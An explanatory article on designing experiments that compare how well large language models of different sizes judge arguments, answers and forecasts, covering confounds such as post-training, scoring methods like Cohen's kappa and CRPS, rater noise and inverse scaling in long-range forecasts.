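# Designing experiments that compare judgement quality across AI model scale

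## What a comparison across model scale compares

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers also use these models to grade other models' answers, researchers have them rate arguments and essays, and some people ask them how likely a future event is. A model that rates, compares or decides in this way is a judge. Experiments on judgement quality across model scale test whether bigger models make better judges. Bigger models often do judge better, but they cost more to run and do worse on some tasks.

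Suppose a researcher asks four models from one developer to judge the same arguments. The models have 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest model agrees most often with human experts who rated the same arguments, and the researcher wants to know whether its size explains this.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with four models of exactly these sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The judges mostly had to pick the better of two answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest model picked correctly 46% of the time, no better than chance, and the largest 68%. On 894 pairs from PandaLM, which covers a broad range of topics, the smallest scored 78% and the largest 77%. The largest judge had a clear advantage only on LLMBar,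 and even there it differed from the other judges in more than its number of parameters.

### How developers make a language model

Training starts with pre-training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions.

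Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. Usually the model first learns to imitate examples of good responses, then learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and then is trained on tasks that reward correct or well-liked answers. Post-training also includes safety training and distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the outputs of a larger one. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

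A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and most of this recipe. A size ladder is a set of models of different sizes from the same family and generation, such as the four Qwen3 judges.

Models that share most of a recipe can still differ in many ways. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest public account of a recipe, documenting two models of 7 and 32 billion parameters down to the training logs. The smaller model read 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage of pre-training, and the larger read 5.5 trillion because the team cut its run short. The larger model had twice the peak learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and processed 8 million tokens per step, compared with 4 million for the smaller. It also trained on 100 billion tokens of long documents, while the smaller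 trained on 50 billion. For the versions that reason step by step, the team prepared separate post-training data for each size, and after the first release it gave the 32-billion model another 21 days of reinforcement learning.

Some of this is hard to avoid because settings that suit a small network may not suit a large one. "The same training at two sizes" can mean identical settings or the best settings for each size, which are different experiments.

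All four Qwen3 judges were pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), but their post-training differed. The three smaller ones learned by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter one did not. Qwen3 models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer unless the user switches this off, and the developer recommends different sampling settings for the two modes. If a researcher leaves reasoning on for one judge and off for another, the comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of size.

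With closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, outsiders cannot even list the differences. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that most providers do not publish such a model's size, its number of training tokens, or whether and how they tuned it to follow instructions. The provider may also add hidden instructions or tools. If one judge can look up a claim with a search engine and another has to rely on memory, the first may look like the better model to an outsider.

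### What people mean by scale

Strictly speaking, scale is a model's size, usually measured by parameter count or training compute. Developers often disclose neither, so many studies order their models by proxies for scale, such as a capability index or release date. An increase in each of these four quantities represents a different change.

| Quantity | What it measures | What a higher value means |
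|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | All the adjustable numbers in the model | The developer built a bigger network, with more room for facts |
| Active parameters | The parameters that take part in producing each token | The model does more arithmetic per token |
| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations in training | The developer spent more on training: a bigger network, more text, or both |
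| General capability index | A pooled score over many benchmarks (standard tests) | The model does better on tests, for whatever reason |
| Release generation | The model's place in a developer's sequence of releases | The developer changed the recipe, with or without a change of size |

*Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates training compute as six times the product of the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the number of passes over the data. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and one pass over 36 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 19 times as many as for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. This ratio matches the ratio of parameters only because both models were trained on the same amount of text.

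When models are trained on different amounts of text, the one with more parameters may not have used more compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compares Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute budget as Gopher but on four times as much data. It did better across a large range of tasks, so anyone comparing the two by parameter count alone would have concluded that larger models perform worse.

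Total and active parameters differ in mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of the network into many "experts" and use only a few of them for any one token. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. The 32-billion judge is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The mixture model has seven times as many total parameters as the dense one but about a third fewer active parameters. It also took less compute to pre-train by Epoch AI's rule, which counts only the active experts. Its base version still scores higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 87.8 against 83.6 for the dense model's base version.

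A study that includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models has to choose whether size means total or active parameters before it can draw a trend. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which compares 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, uses total parameters. That choice has some support where knowledge matters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

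A capability index is calculated from test results alone. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI explains in its *Methodology*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure fits these values jointly to all the known scores, and the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The calculation doesn't use compute, release date or developer. If judges with a higher index judge better, then models that are good at tests are also good at judging, but this result doesn't show how judging relates to model size.

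Comparing release generations introduces another kind of change, because newer models perform better with the same number of parameters. The Qwen team rates its 14-billion-parameter base model as comparable to the previous generation's 32-billion one, and its 32-billion model as comparable to the previous 72-billion one. More generally, *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates from widely used benchmarks that capability per parameter doubles about every three months.

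Memory for facts seems to be an exception. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found that factual recall rose with parameter count, while release date made no measurable difference. A judge that has to know whether a claim is true may therefore gain from size, while one that only has to follow an argument may gain more from being new, but this is a guess because Li tested recall, not judging. Newer releases do not always judge better, either. Yang and colleagues also compared four successive releases of MiniMax, another Chinese model, and found no reliable improvement from any one to the next.

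### The buyer's question and the scientist's question

A company that wants to grade ten thousand customer-service replies needs to know which released model judges best. If the 32-billion-parameter model judges better because of its post-training, the cause doesn't matter to the company, since it gets the post-training along with the parameters.

A scientist who wants to know what size alone does needs models that differ in size and in as little else as possible. For this purpose, the post-training of the 32-billion judge is a confound, meaning something that changes together with scale and could explain the result instead. The same difference can be part of the product for the buyer, so researchers need to settle the question before they can list the confounds.

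Confounds also matter to buyers. If the researcher's prompt happens to suit one model, or an output limit cuts off another mid-reasoning, the result will mislead a company that plans to use the models under other conditions.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied both questions in *Is Capability a Liability?* They asked 28 models to forecast quantities such as treasury and population in a simulated strategy game, and ordered the models by the Epoch index. Models with a higher index forecast better for the nearest dates but worse for the most distant ones. The rank correlation for the most distant dates was −0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02). A forecaster who picks a model by its headline score would therefore risk getting worse long-range forecasts.

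The correlation cannot establish a cause, because the index tends to vary with release date, post-training, architecture and each provider's practices. Merrill and colleagues therefore added a small experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 family. They compared models of 70 and 405 billion parameters, each as a base model and after post-training, on artificial epidemics that grow fast and then collapse. Size and post-training each made the long-range forecasts worse, and together they made them worse still. This experiment is much better evidence about size than the correlation across 28 models, but it covers only two sizes from a single family.

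Comparing the four Qwen3 judges is a fair way to choose among them, at least for questions like those in the test. Yang and colleagues describe the series as only approximating a change in parameter count alone, so the comparison is suggestive evidence about how scale affects judgement.

### Four designs and the shapes of a trend

Researchers can choose from four main designs. A panel compares released models from many developers to find properties associated with good judgement. Trott and colleagues did this with 41 open models, using parameter count, training tokens and instruction tuning as separate predictors. A size ladder compares models of different sizes within one family and generation. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, added a size ladder after a reviewer asked for one, because a comparison across vendors mixes the effects of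 scale with those of training recipe.

A before-and-after comparison compares base models with their post-trained versions, ideally at several sizes, to separate the effects of post-training from those of pre-training and size. A practical obstacle for the running example is that Qwen3 has public base models up to 14 billion parameters but none for the 32-billion-parameter version, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes.

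The remaining design follows checkpoints through training, or repeats a training run with a different seed, the number that determines its random choices. This design depends on developers being unusually open. The Pythia models, which *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) draws on, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. They come about as close as public models do to differing only in size, though they are small and old by 2026 standards.

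Each design yields a trend in some measure of judgement quality across scale. The trend can rise, as it did for the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, or stay flat, as it did on PandaLM. It can also fall, which researchers call inverse scaling. This happened in the long-range forecasts of Merrill and colleagues, where the capability index stands in for scale. In U-shaped scaling, the trend falls and then rises. Real results often don't fit any of these patterns neatly. In *JudgeSense*, Qwen3 judges of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed no consistent gain in stability with size, and the 14-billion-parameter judge was the most stable on one task.

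The shape a researcher sees depends partly on which model sizes the experiment includes. Two sizes can only show a line, so detecting a U takes at least three, with sizes on both sides of the dip. The choice of smallest model also matters. On LLMBar, the Qwen3 judges rose from 46% to 62% between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but gained only six more points between 4 and 32 billion. After Yang and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, the first step was the only statistically significant one on LLMBar. Without the smallest model, they would have found no significant gain between neighbouring sizes on that benchmark.

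## Scoring judgements when there is no agreed answer

The shape of a trend also depends on how the researcher scores the judges. LLMBar comes with an answer key that marks the better answer in each pair. A researcher who asks four models to judge philosophical arguments has no such key, because even careful experts may disagree about whether, for example, an objection to utilitarianism succeeds.

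### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers can score forecasts by waiting for the outcome and then applying a scoring rule, a formula that rewards probabilities close to what happened. This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it only works for questions that events will settle, and the wait can be long. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because a judge who gave an event a 70% chance may have been right about the odds even if it didn't happen.

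Experts can rate answers to questions that events will never settle. Their ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and they reflect the experts' blind spots. Human preferences, where people say which of two answers they like better, are cheaper. But people sometimes like a wrong answer, so a judge that predicts preferences well may be poor at spotting mistakes.

A model's judgements can be checked for logical consistency without an answer key, because people may know how the answers to two questions must relate even when nobody knows the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes this for systems whose answers humans can't verify, such as strong chess programs and forecasters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies it to probabilities. The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability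 of either one, or lower than the sum of their probabilities minus 1. If a model gives A 70% and B 60%, its probability for both must be between 30% and 60%.

If an answer falls outside that range, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the numbers are right, since a model that replies "50%" to every question always passes.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

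*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a score meant to measure reasoning on questions that experiments and proofs can't settle, such as those in philosophy or in planning for risks from AI. The score combines expert ratings, logical consistency and questions with known answers. The team comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

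LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) accounts for 60% of the index's weight. It contains 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. Experts and models use the same rubric, which has seven scales from 0 to 1. These include how central the attacked claim is to the position, how strongly the argument refutes it, and how good the argument is overall.

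*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the dataset, includes an example. The position text tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the first premise only describes what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

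According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Correlation ignores how generous a judge is in general, so rating every argument 0.2 too high doesn't lower a judge's score. This avoids a problem that the 2025 paper describes. The average overall rating in the dataset was only a bit over 0.3, and most models had a larger squared error than someone who gave every argument that average. A score based on squared error would therefore mostly reward a judge for expecting weak arguments. But correlation isn't enough for anyone who wants to discard all arguments below a fixed rating, because they also need to know how generous the judge is.

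ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) makes up 20% of the index. Separate copies of a model give probabilities or preference orderings for related questions, and the score depends on whether the answers satisfy consistency constraints. Models wrote nearly 14,000 of these constraints, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards the index.

The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. The questions describe situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. A further 130 questions have no objectively correct answer, so they don't count toward the score. Random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right, according to Epoch AI.

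On the combined index, 0 is guessing and 100 is the highest possible score. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 100 on two of the three parts but only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. The weighted average of these estimates is 91. In August 2026 the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 ± 2.1.

The scores of the labs' best models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Like any trend across releases, this one reflects other changes besides model size. The index also combines validity with consistency, so a model could raise its score just by contradicting itself less. DTBench can contribute little to further increases, because Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of its questions correctly.

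### LMCA scores across sizes

The 2025 paper is more informative about model size because it ranks about 40 models on an earlier version of LMCA. It uses two measures of error, and lower is better on both. For the ranking error, a judge compares critiques of the same position, and each pair it puts in the wrong order adds the difference between the expert's two ratings. Random ratings score 0.173 on this measure. The rating error is a weighted average of how far the judge's ratings are from the expert's across the rubric.

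| Models, from highest to lowest tier | Ranking error | Rating error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 0.080, 0.103, 0.152 | 0.211, 0.291, 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.127, 0.128, 0.173 | 0.338, 0.356, 0.433 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 0.115, 0.118, 0.146 | 0.319, 0.375, 0.409 |
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.099, 0.098 | 0.242, 0.279 |

Higher-tier models generally judge better, though tier is only a proxy for scale. The margins of error are about ±0.02 for the ranking error and ±0.01 for the rating error. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are tied on ranking error but differ clearly on rating error. GPT-5 nano is much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at ranking critiques, but has about the same rating error.

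Qwen3 models have known sizes, but their results don't establish a size trend in either direction. The 4-billion-parameter model has a ranking error of 0.142, the 8-billion model 0.164 and a 30-billion mixture-of-experts model 0.139. The 4- and 30-billion models are updated versions from July 2025, while the 8-billion model is the original release. The original 30-billion model had an error of 0.152, so the update reduced its error by 0.013, about as much as the difference between the original 8- and 30-billion models. All these differences are within the margins of error.

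*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows more directly that training can change a model's score without changing its size. Fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B on expert ratings from LMCA closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge, on critiques held out from training. In one longer run, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

Much of the gain came from weak critiques written by models. Before the extra training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of these, compared with 10% of equally weak critiques by humans. Afterwards it rated none of them that highly. The model may have learned to distrust fluent prose, although its gains survived when the experimenters had the critiques reworded. The dataset's construction could also play a part. Cooper's team deliberately added model-written critiques that their best judges disagreed about or rated highly, so LMCA contains many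 critiques that tend to mislead judges resembling those models.

### Consistent judges that are wrong

ACCoRD compares a model's answers to different questions. A simpler test of consistency, called test-retest reliability, repeats the same question and counts how often the verdict stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it as part of a study of 21 judges from nine providers. Most of the judges also saw each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge should pick the answer shown first exactly half the time. The study defines position bias as how far a judge's rate is from half.

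Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, 0.192, which means that it chose the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, it picked the right answer only 64.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination in a milder form, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The experimenters set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a judge with a consistent bias will repeat it almost perfectly.

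The order of two answers has no bearing on their quality, so a test of consistency should include swapping them. Average position bias can mislead when researchers compare model sizes. GPT-5.4 mini had an average bias of only 0.013, compared with 0.083 for the larger GPT-5.4, but it changed its verdict after a swap more often, in 13.7% of pairs compared with 11.4%. The small model's changes went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

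A judge that always chose the longer answer could pass all of these consistency tests and still be wrong. The tests can rule a judge out, but showing that its judgements are valid requires comparing them with a reference from outside the judge.

Other models' verdicts can't serve as the reference for scoring judgements. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small judge models, whose scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. If a researcher used the largest model's verdicts as the reference, models might seem to improve with size only because they were becoming more like the largest one.

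### Correcting for lucky agreement

A judge that flips a coin between two answers will agree with the human label about half the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as before. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. For Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, observed agreement is 0.645 and chance agreement is about 0.5, so κ is about (0.645 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.29.

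Kappa (κ) allows fairer comparisons between benchmarks with different numbers of options, but researchers who compare it with raw agreement have to calculate both on the same items. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, exceeds κ by 34 to 41 percentage points. They attribute this gap to chance agreement and say that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. With three equally common labels (A, B or a tie), however, chance agreement is one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.78. Most of the gap more likely arises because they excluded ties from the raw figure but counted them in κ.

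Kappa can also look too low when one label dominates. Suppose a judge and a human each call 95% of responses acceptable, and they agree on 95% of the responses. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so κ is only 0.47. *SpecEval* (2025) reports this problem in a study where most model responses complied with the rules. It compared the judges' κ with the κ between human raters on the same task. The human raters agreed no better with one another than with the judges, so the low values did not indicate bad judges.

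### What noisy raters do to a trend

Human ratings contain noise. Raters get tired, read a sentence differently or hesitate between two scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the items, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. Noise pulls every correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings)

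Suppose the reliability is 0.5, a small judge's true correlation with the quality of the arguments is 0.80, and a large judge's is 0.90. The researcher will observe correlations of about 0.57 and 0.64. Both judges look mediocre, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, which makes it harder to detect.

A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55, so the researchers averaged three ratings per item. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided their errors are independent. The table applies this formula to the two judges.

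| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | True 0.80 appears as | True 0.90 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Researchers can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate what the correlation would be without random rating error. This makes tasks with different raters easier to compare, but it widens the margin of error by the same factor, so it doesn't make a trend easier to detect.

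Comparisons across tasks need to correct for how much experts agree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. The low values were mostly in open-ended counselling and complex clinical texts, possibly because experts agree less on those tasks. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that judges match humans better on the qualities that humans agree about, such as completeness. Keeping only the items on which all raters agree would leave about a quarter of the data in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). Those items are probably also the easiest, so a small model may do as well on them as a large one.

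Attenuation may not explain every flat trend, though. Across three successive OpenAI flagships, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, κ rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. Random noise shrinks all scores by roughly the same factor, so a score that would double without noise should still nearly double with it. The newer models seem to have become much better at finding the correct answer but hardly any better at predicting what people prefer.

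### Judges that are better than their raters

Errors that the raters share can reverse a trend, whereas random noise can flatten it but can't reverse it on average. Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of answers and pick the wrong answer in 20 of them because it sounds more confident. A small judge with the same bias makes the same 20 mistakes and 5 others, so it is right 75% of the time and agrees with the raters 95% of the time. A large judge makes only 5 of those 20 mistakes and 5 others, so it is right 90% of the time but agrees with the raters only 80% of the time. A researcher who scored the judges by their agreement with the raters would report that judgement gets worse with scale.

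This example is invented, but wrong labels do hide good judgement. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports that many supposed model mistakes in existing datasets were label errors, and that correcting the labels raised the models' scores substantially. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, argues that researchers can no longer treat human agreement as the upper limit for a model. If scores fall as models grow, someone should therefore reread the items where the large model and the raters disagree, ideally without knowing which verdict is the model's.

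Adding more raters doesn't remove the errors they share, because the average contains them too. Adjudication can help. Raters first judge alone, then discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings if they have overlooked something. Cooper's team tried this with 52 LMCA critiques, which four to six people rated and then discussed for seven to eight hours. The raters were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

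Before the discussion, the raters' average distance from the final consensus ranged from 0.08 to 0.13, and afterwards it ranged from 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5's rating error was 0.206 against the main rater's first ratings and 0.169 against the consensus, an apparent improvement of almost a fifth that came only from changing the reference.

The consensus still has weaknesses as a reference. It includes each rater's own ratings, which makes the human raters look closer to it than someone whose ratings were not included. The main rater could also see the best models' verdicts when she double-checked her ratings, and elsewhere in the dataset she reviewed her largest disagreements with them. These checks will have caught some mistakes, but nobody checked in the same way for mistakes she shared with the models, so the reference may favour the strongest models of the time.

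### Measuring the human ceiling

A score is easier to interpret alongside a human ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. One is how well a typical rater matches the average of the other raters. The other is the best score any judge could get against noisy ratings, which is the square root of the ratings' reliability. By that formula, the estimated LMCA ceiling of 85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72.

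A typical rater's agreement with the consensus can be far below the highest agreement possible. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, scored 130 recordings of English learners, each of which about 80 trained people had rated. A single rating had a reliability of 0.37, while the average of all the ratings had a reliability of 0.98. A typical rater correlated with the consensus at 0.62, and the highest possible correlation was 0.99. An automatic system that combined speech timing with a language model's judgement reached 0.82, which was higher than most individual raters but below the maximum.

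Experimenters also have to score the model and the humans against the same reference. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which covers the quality of scientific figures, two human raters were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, and the best model was within one point of the human average 93.4% of the time. An average is less noisy than a single rater and therefore easier to match, so the model's higher figure doesn't show that it judges better than humans.

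Before testing any judges, researchers should measure how well human labellers agree, because this limits how closely a judge can be expected to match their labels. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labelled the same 90 astronomy items and agreed at a κ of 0.17, while the models agreed with one another at 0.20 to 0.71. The human labels were so unreliable that comparing large and small judges against them would mostly have measured noise. The paper proposes clearer labels for the next version, and a check of human agreement before anyone scores a judge against them.

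## Panels of released models from many developers

The easiest way to look for a trend is a panel design, which means giving the same questions to released models from several developers, scoring each model, and correlating the scores with parameter count or a capability index. Many panels use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which compares two orderings of the same models. It is +1 if the largest model judges best, the next largest judges next best and so on, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

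A panel suits the buyer's question because its models are products that a company can use, and ρ shows how far the company can rely on size or a public ranking when choosing among them.

Too many things change from one model to the next for these panels to answer the scientist's question. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A model with a high score is therefore likely to be recent and trained to reason, and either could affect its judgement. Developers also post-train their models differently. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the Qwen3 and Gemma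 reports describe no such stage.

The order of the models is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either model could be more capable. Small models are harder to place because Epoch AI gives priority to testing the strongest models (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Random errors in the index pull a correlation towards zero, as noisy human ratings do.

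### Forecasting in a simulated world

The forecasting study by Merrill, Lee and Karger starts with a panel and then tries to find out what causes the trend. Its main questions come from the benchmark in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which is built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60, including the history of each civilisation's treasury, cities and technologies. It then forecasts these quantities at seven later turns, from 90 to 270. The researchers get the answers by running the game forward, so they don't have to wait for real events.

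The benchmark also includes questions about turn 60 itself, which a model can answer by reading the report. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no mistakes on these, so misreading is unlikely to explain their bad forecasts.

For each quantity, the model gives five percentiles. A 90th percentile of 900 gold, for example, means the model sees a 90% chance that the treasury will hold 900 gold or less. The main panel had 28 models from seven developers, with index values from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). Merrill and colleagues set the sign of ρ so that a positive value means models with a higher index forecast better. ρ was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and fell to −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

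The reversal appeared in quantities that often collapse. A civilisation's treasury, for example, ended more than 40% below its peak in 91% of the simulated games. The longest-range correlation was −0.46 for treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall (+0.22), and for the overall game score (+0.12). Only the treasury result is statistically significant by itself. When the researchers combined the four quantities that can fall, the correlation was clearer, at −0.50.

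### Two scoring rules, two trends

The direction of the trend also depends on the scoring rule. For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

A forecast of a quantity needs a rule that also takes into account how far off it was. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does this:

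CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any value of x, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be x or less?" The CRPS adds up these Brier scores across all values of x. Lower scores are better under both rules.

Suppose two models forecast how much gold a treasury will hold, and it ends up holding 600. The yes-or-no question is whether it will hold more than 500.

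| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 400 gold | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of 600 gold | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 1,600 gold | 0% | 40% |
| Chance of more than 500 gold | 50% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CRPS | 50 | 162 |

The stronger model is better on the yes-or-no question because it gave a 90% chance to something that happened. But it gave a 40% chance to 1,600 gold, which was far too high. Between 600 and 1,600, its forecast is wrong by 0.4 at every threshold, which adds 0.4² × 1,000 = 160 to its CRPS. The remaining 2 points come from the range between 400 and 600. The weaker model is wrong by 0.5 over a range of only 200 gold, so its CRPS is 0.5² × 200 = 50.

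Merrill and colleagues found the same disagreement in real forecasts. On the game's yes-or-no questions, models with a higher index forecast better (ρ = +0.45). To check that this wasn't just because the questions were different, the researchers also calculated yes-or-no probabilities from the percentile forecasts, using the median outcome as the threshold. For the four quantities that can fall, models with a higher index did better by the Brier score (ρ = +0.50) but worse by the CRPS (ρ = −0.51) on the same forecasts.

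Models with a higher index tended to give a higher 90th percentile, while their 10th percentile was about as accurate as that of other models. Across the panel, only 61% of the long-range outcomes fell below the 90th percentile instead of the intended 90%, and models with a higher index came closer to 90%. But most outcomes were far below the 90th percentile, and the CRPS penalises a high 90th percentile in those cases.

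A company that only needs to know whether a quantity will pass a limit could therefore reasonably prefer the models that score worse on the CRPS. An organization that has to plan for the size of the quantity, such as a hospital ordering supplies for an epidemic, should worry about the overshooting.

### Epidemics that grow and then slow down

The game has too many moving parts to show what triggers the overshooting, so the researchers created 50 artificial epidemics. The number of new infections each day depends on how many people are infected and how many can still catch the disease:

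new infections = β × S × I / N

S is the number of people who can still be infected, I is the number currently infected, N is the population, and β sets how fast the disease spreads. Cases grow faster at first, then more slowly as S shrinks. Between days 70 and 149, an intervention also cuts β by 30% to 70%. The models received 60 days of data from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

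Models with a higher index did worse, with a ρ of −0.57, or −0.62 when one small Qwen2.5 model was added to the panel. As a control, the researchers used series that grow in a straight line, drop suddenly and then resume their old trend. On these, models with a higher index did better, with a ρ of +0.61 including the same extra model. The paper gives slightly different figures for the control in different places, and one passage calls the relationship null, but none of the figures shows a reversal. When the drop in a straight-line series was permanent, ρ was +0.70.

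These controls rule out a sudden drop as a sufficient cause. They don't show whether accelerating growth is enough on its own or has to be followed by a slowdown, because the study has no series that accelerates throughout.

On real data, models with a higher index also did worse on COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen these examples because the trend had already broken. Measles is a fairer test because they used 1,339 series of weekly cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, without selecting for severe seasons. For forecasts 16 and 20 weeks ahead, ρ was −0.40 and −0.41. They found no clear relationship for influenza.

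Knowing the history didn't always improve the forecasts. When the researchers asked four models directly what was happening during 12 episodes of hyperinflation, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. But in one forecast of Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then extrapolated the trend anyway. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high. This error differs from those in earlier inverse-scaling tasks in which misleading details distracted larger models, because the model had already mentioned the relevant possibility.

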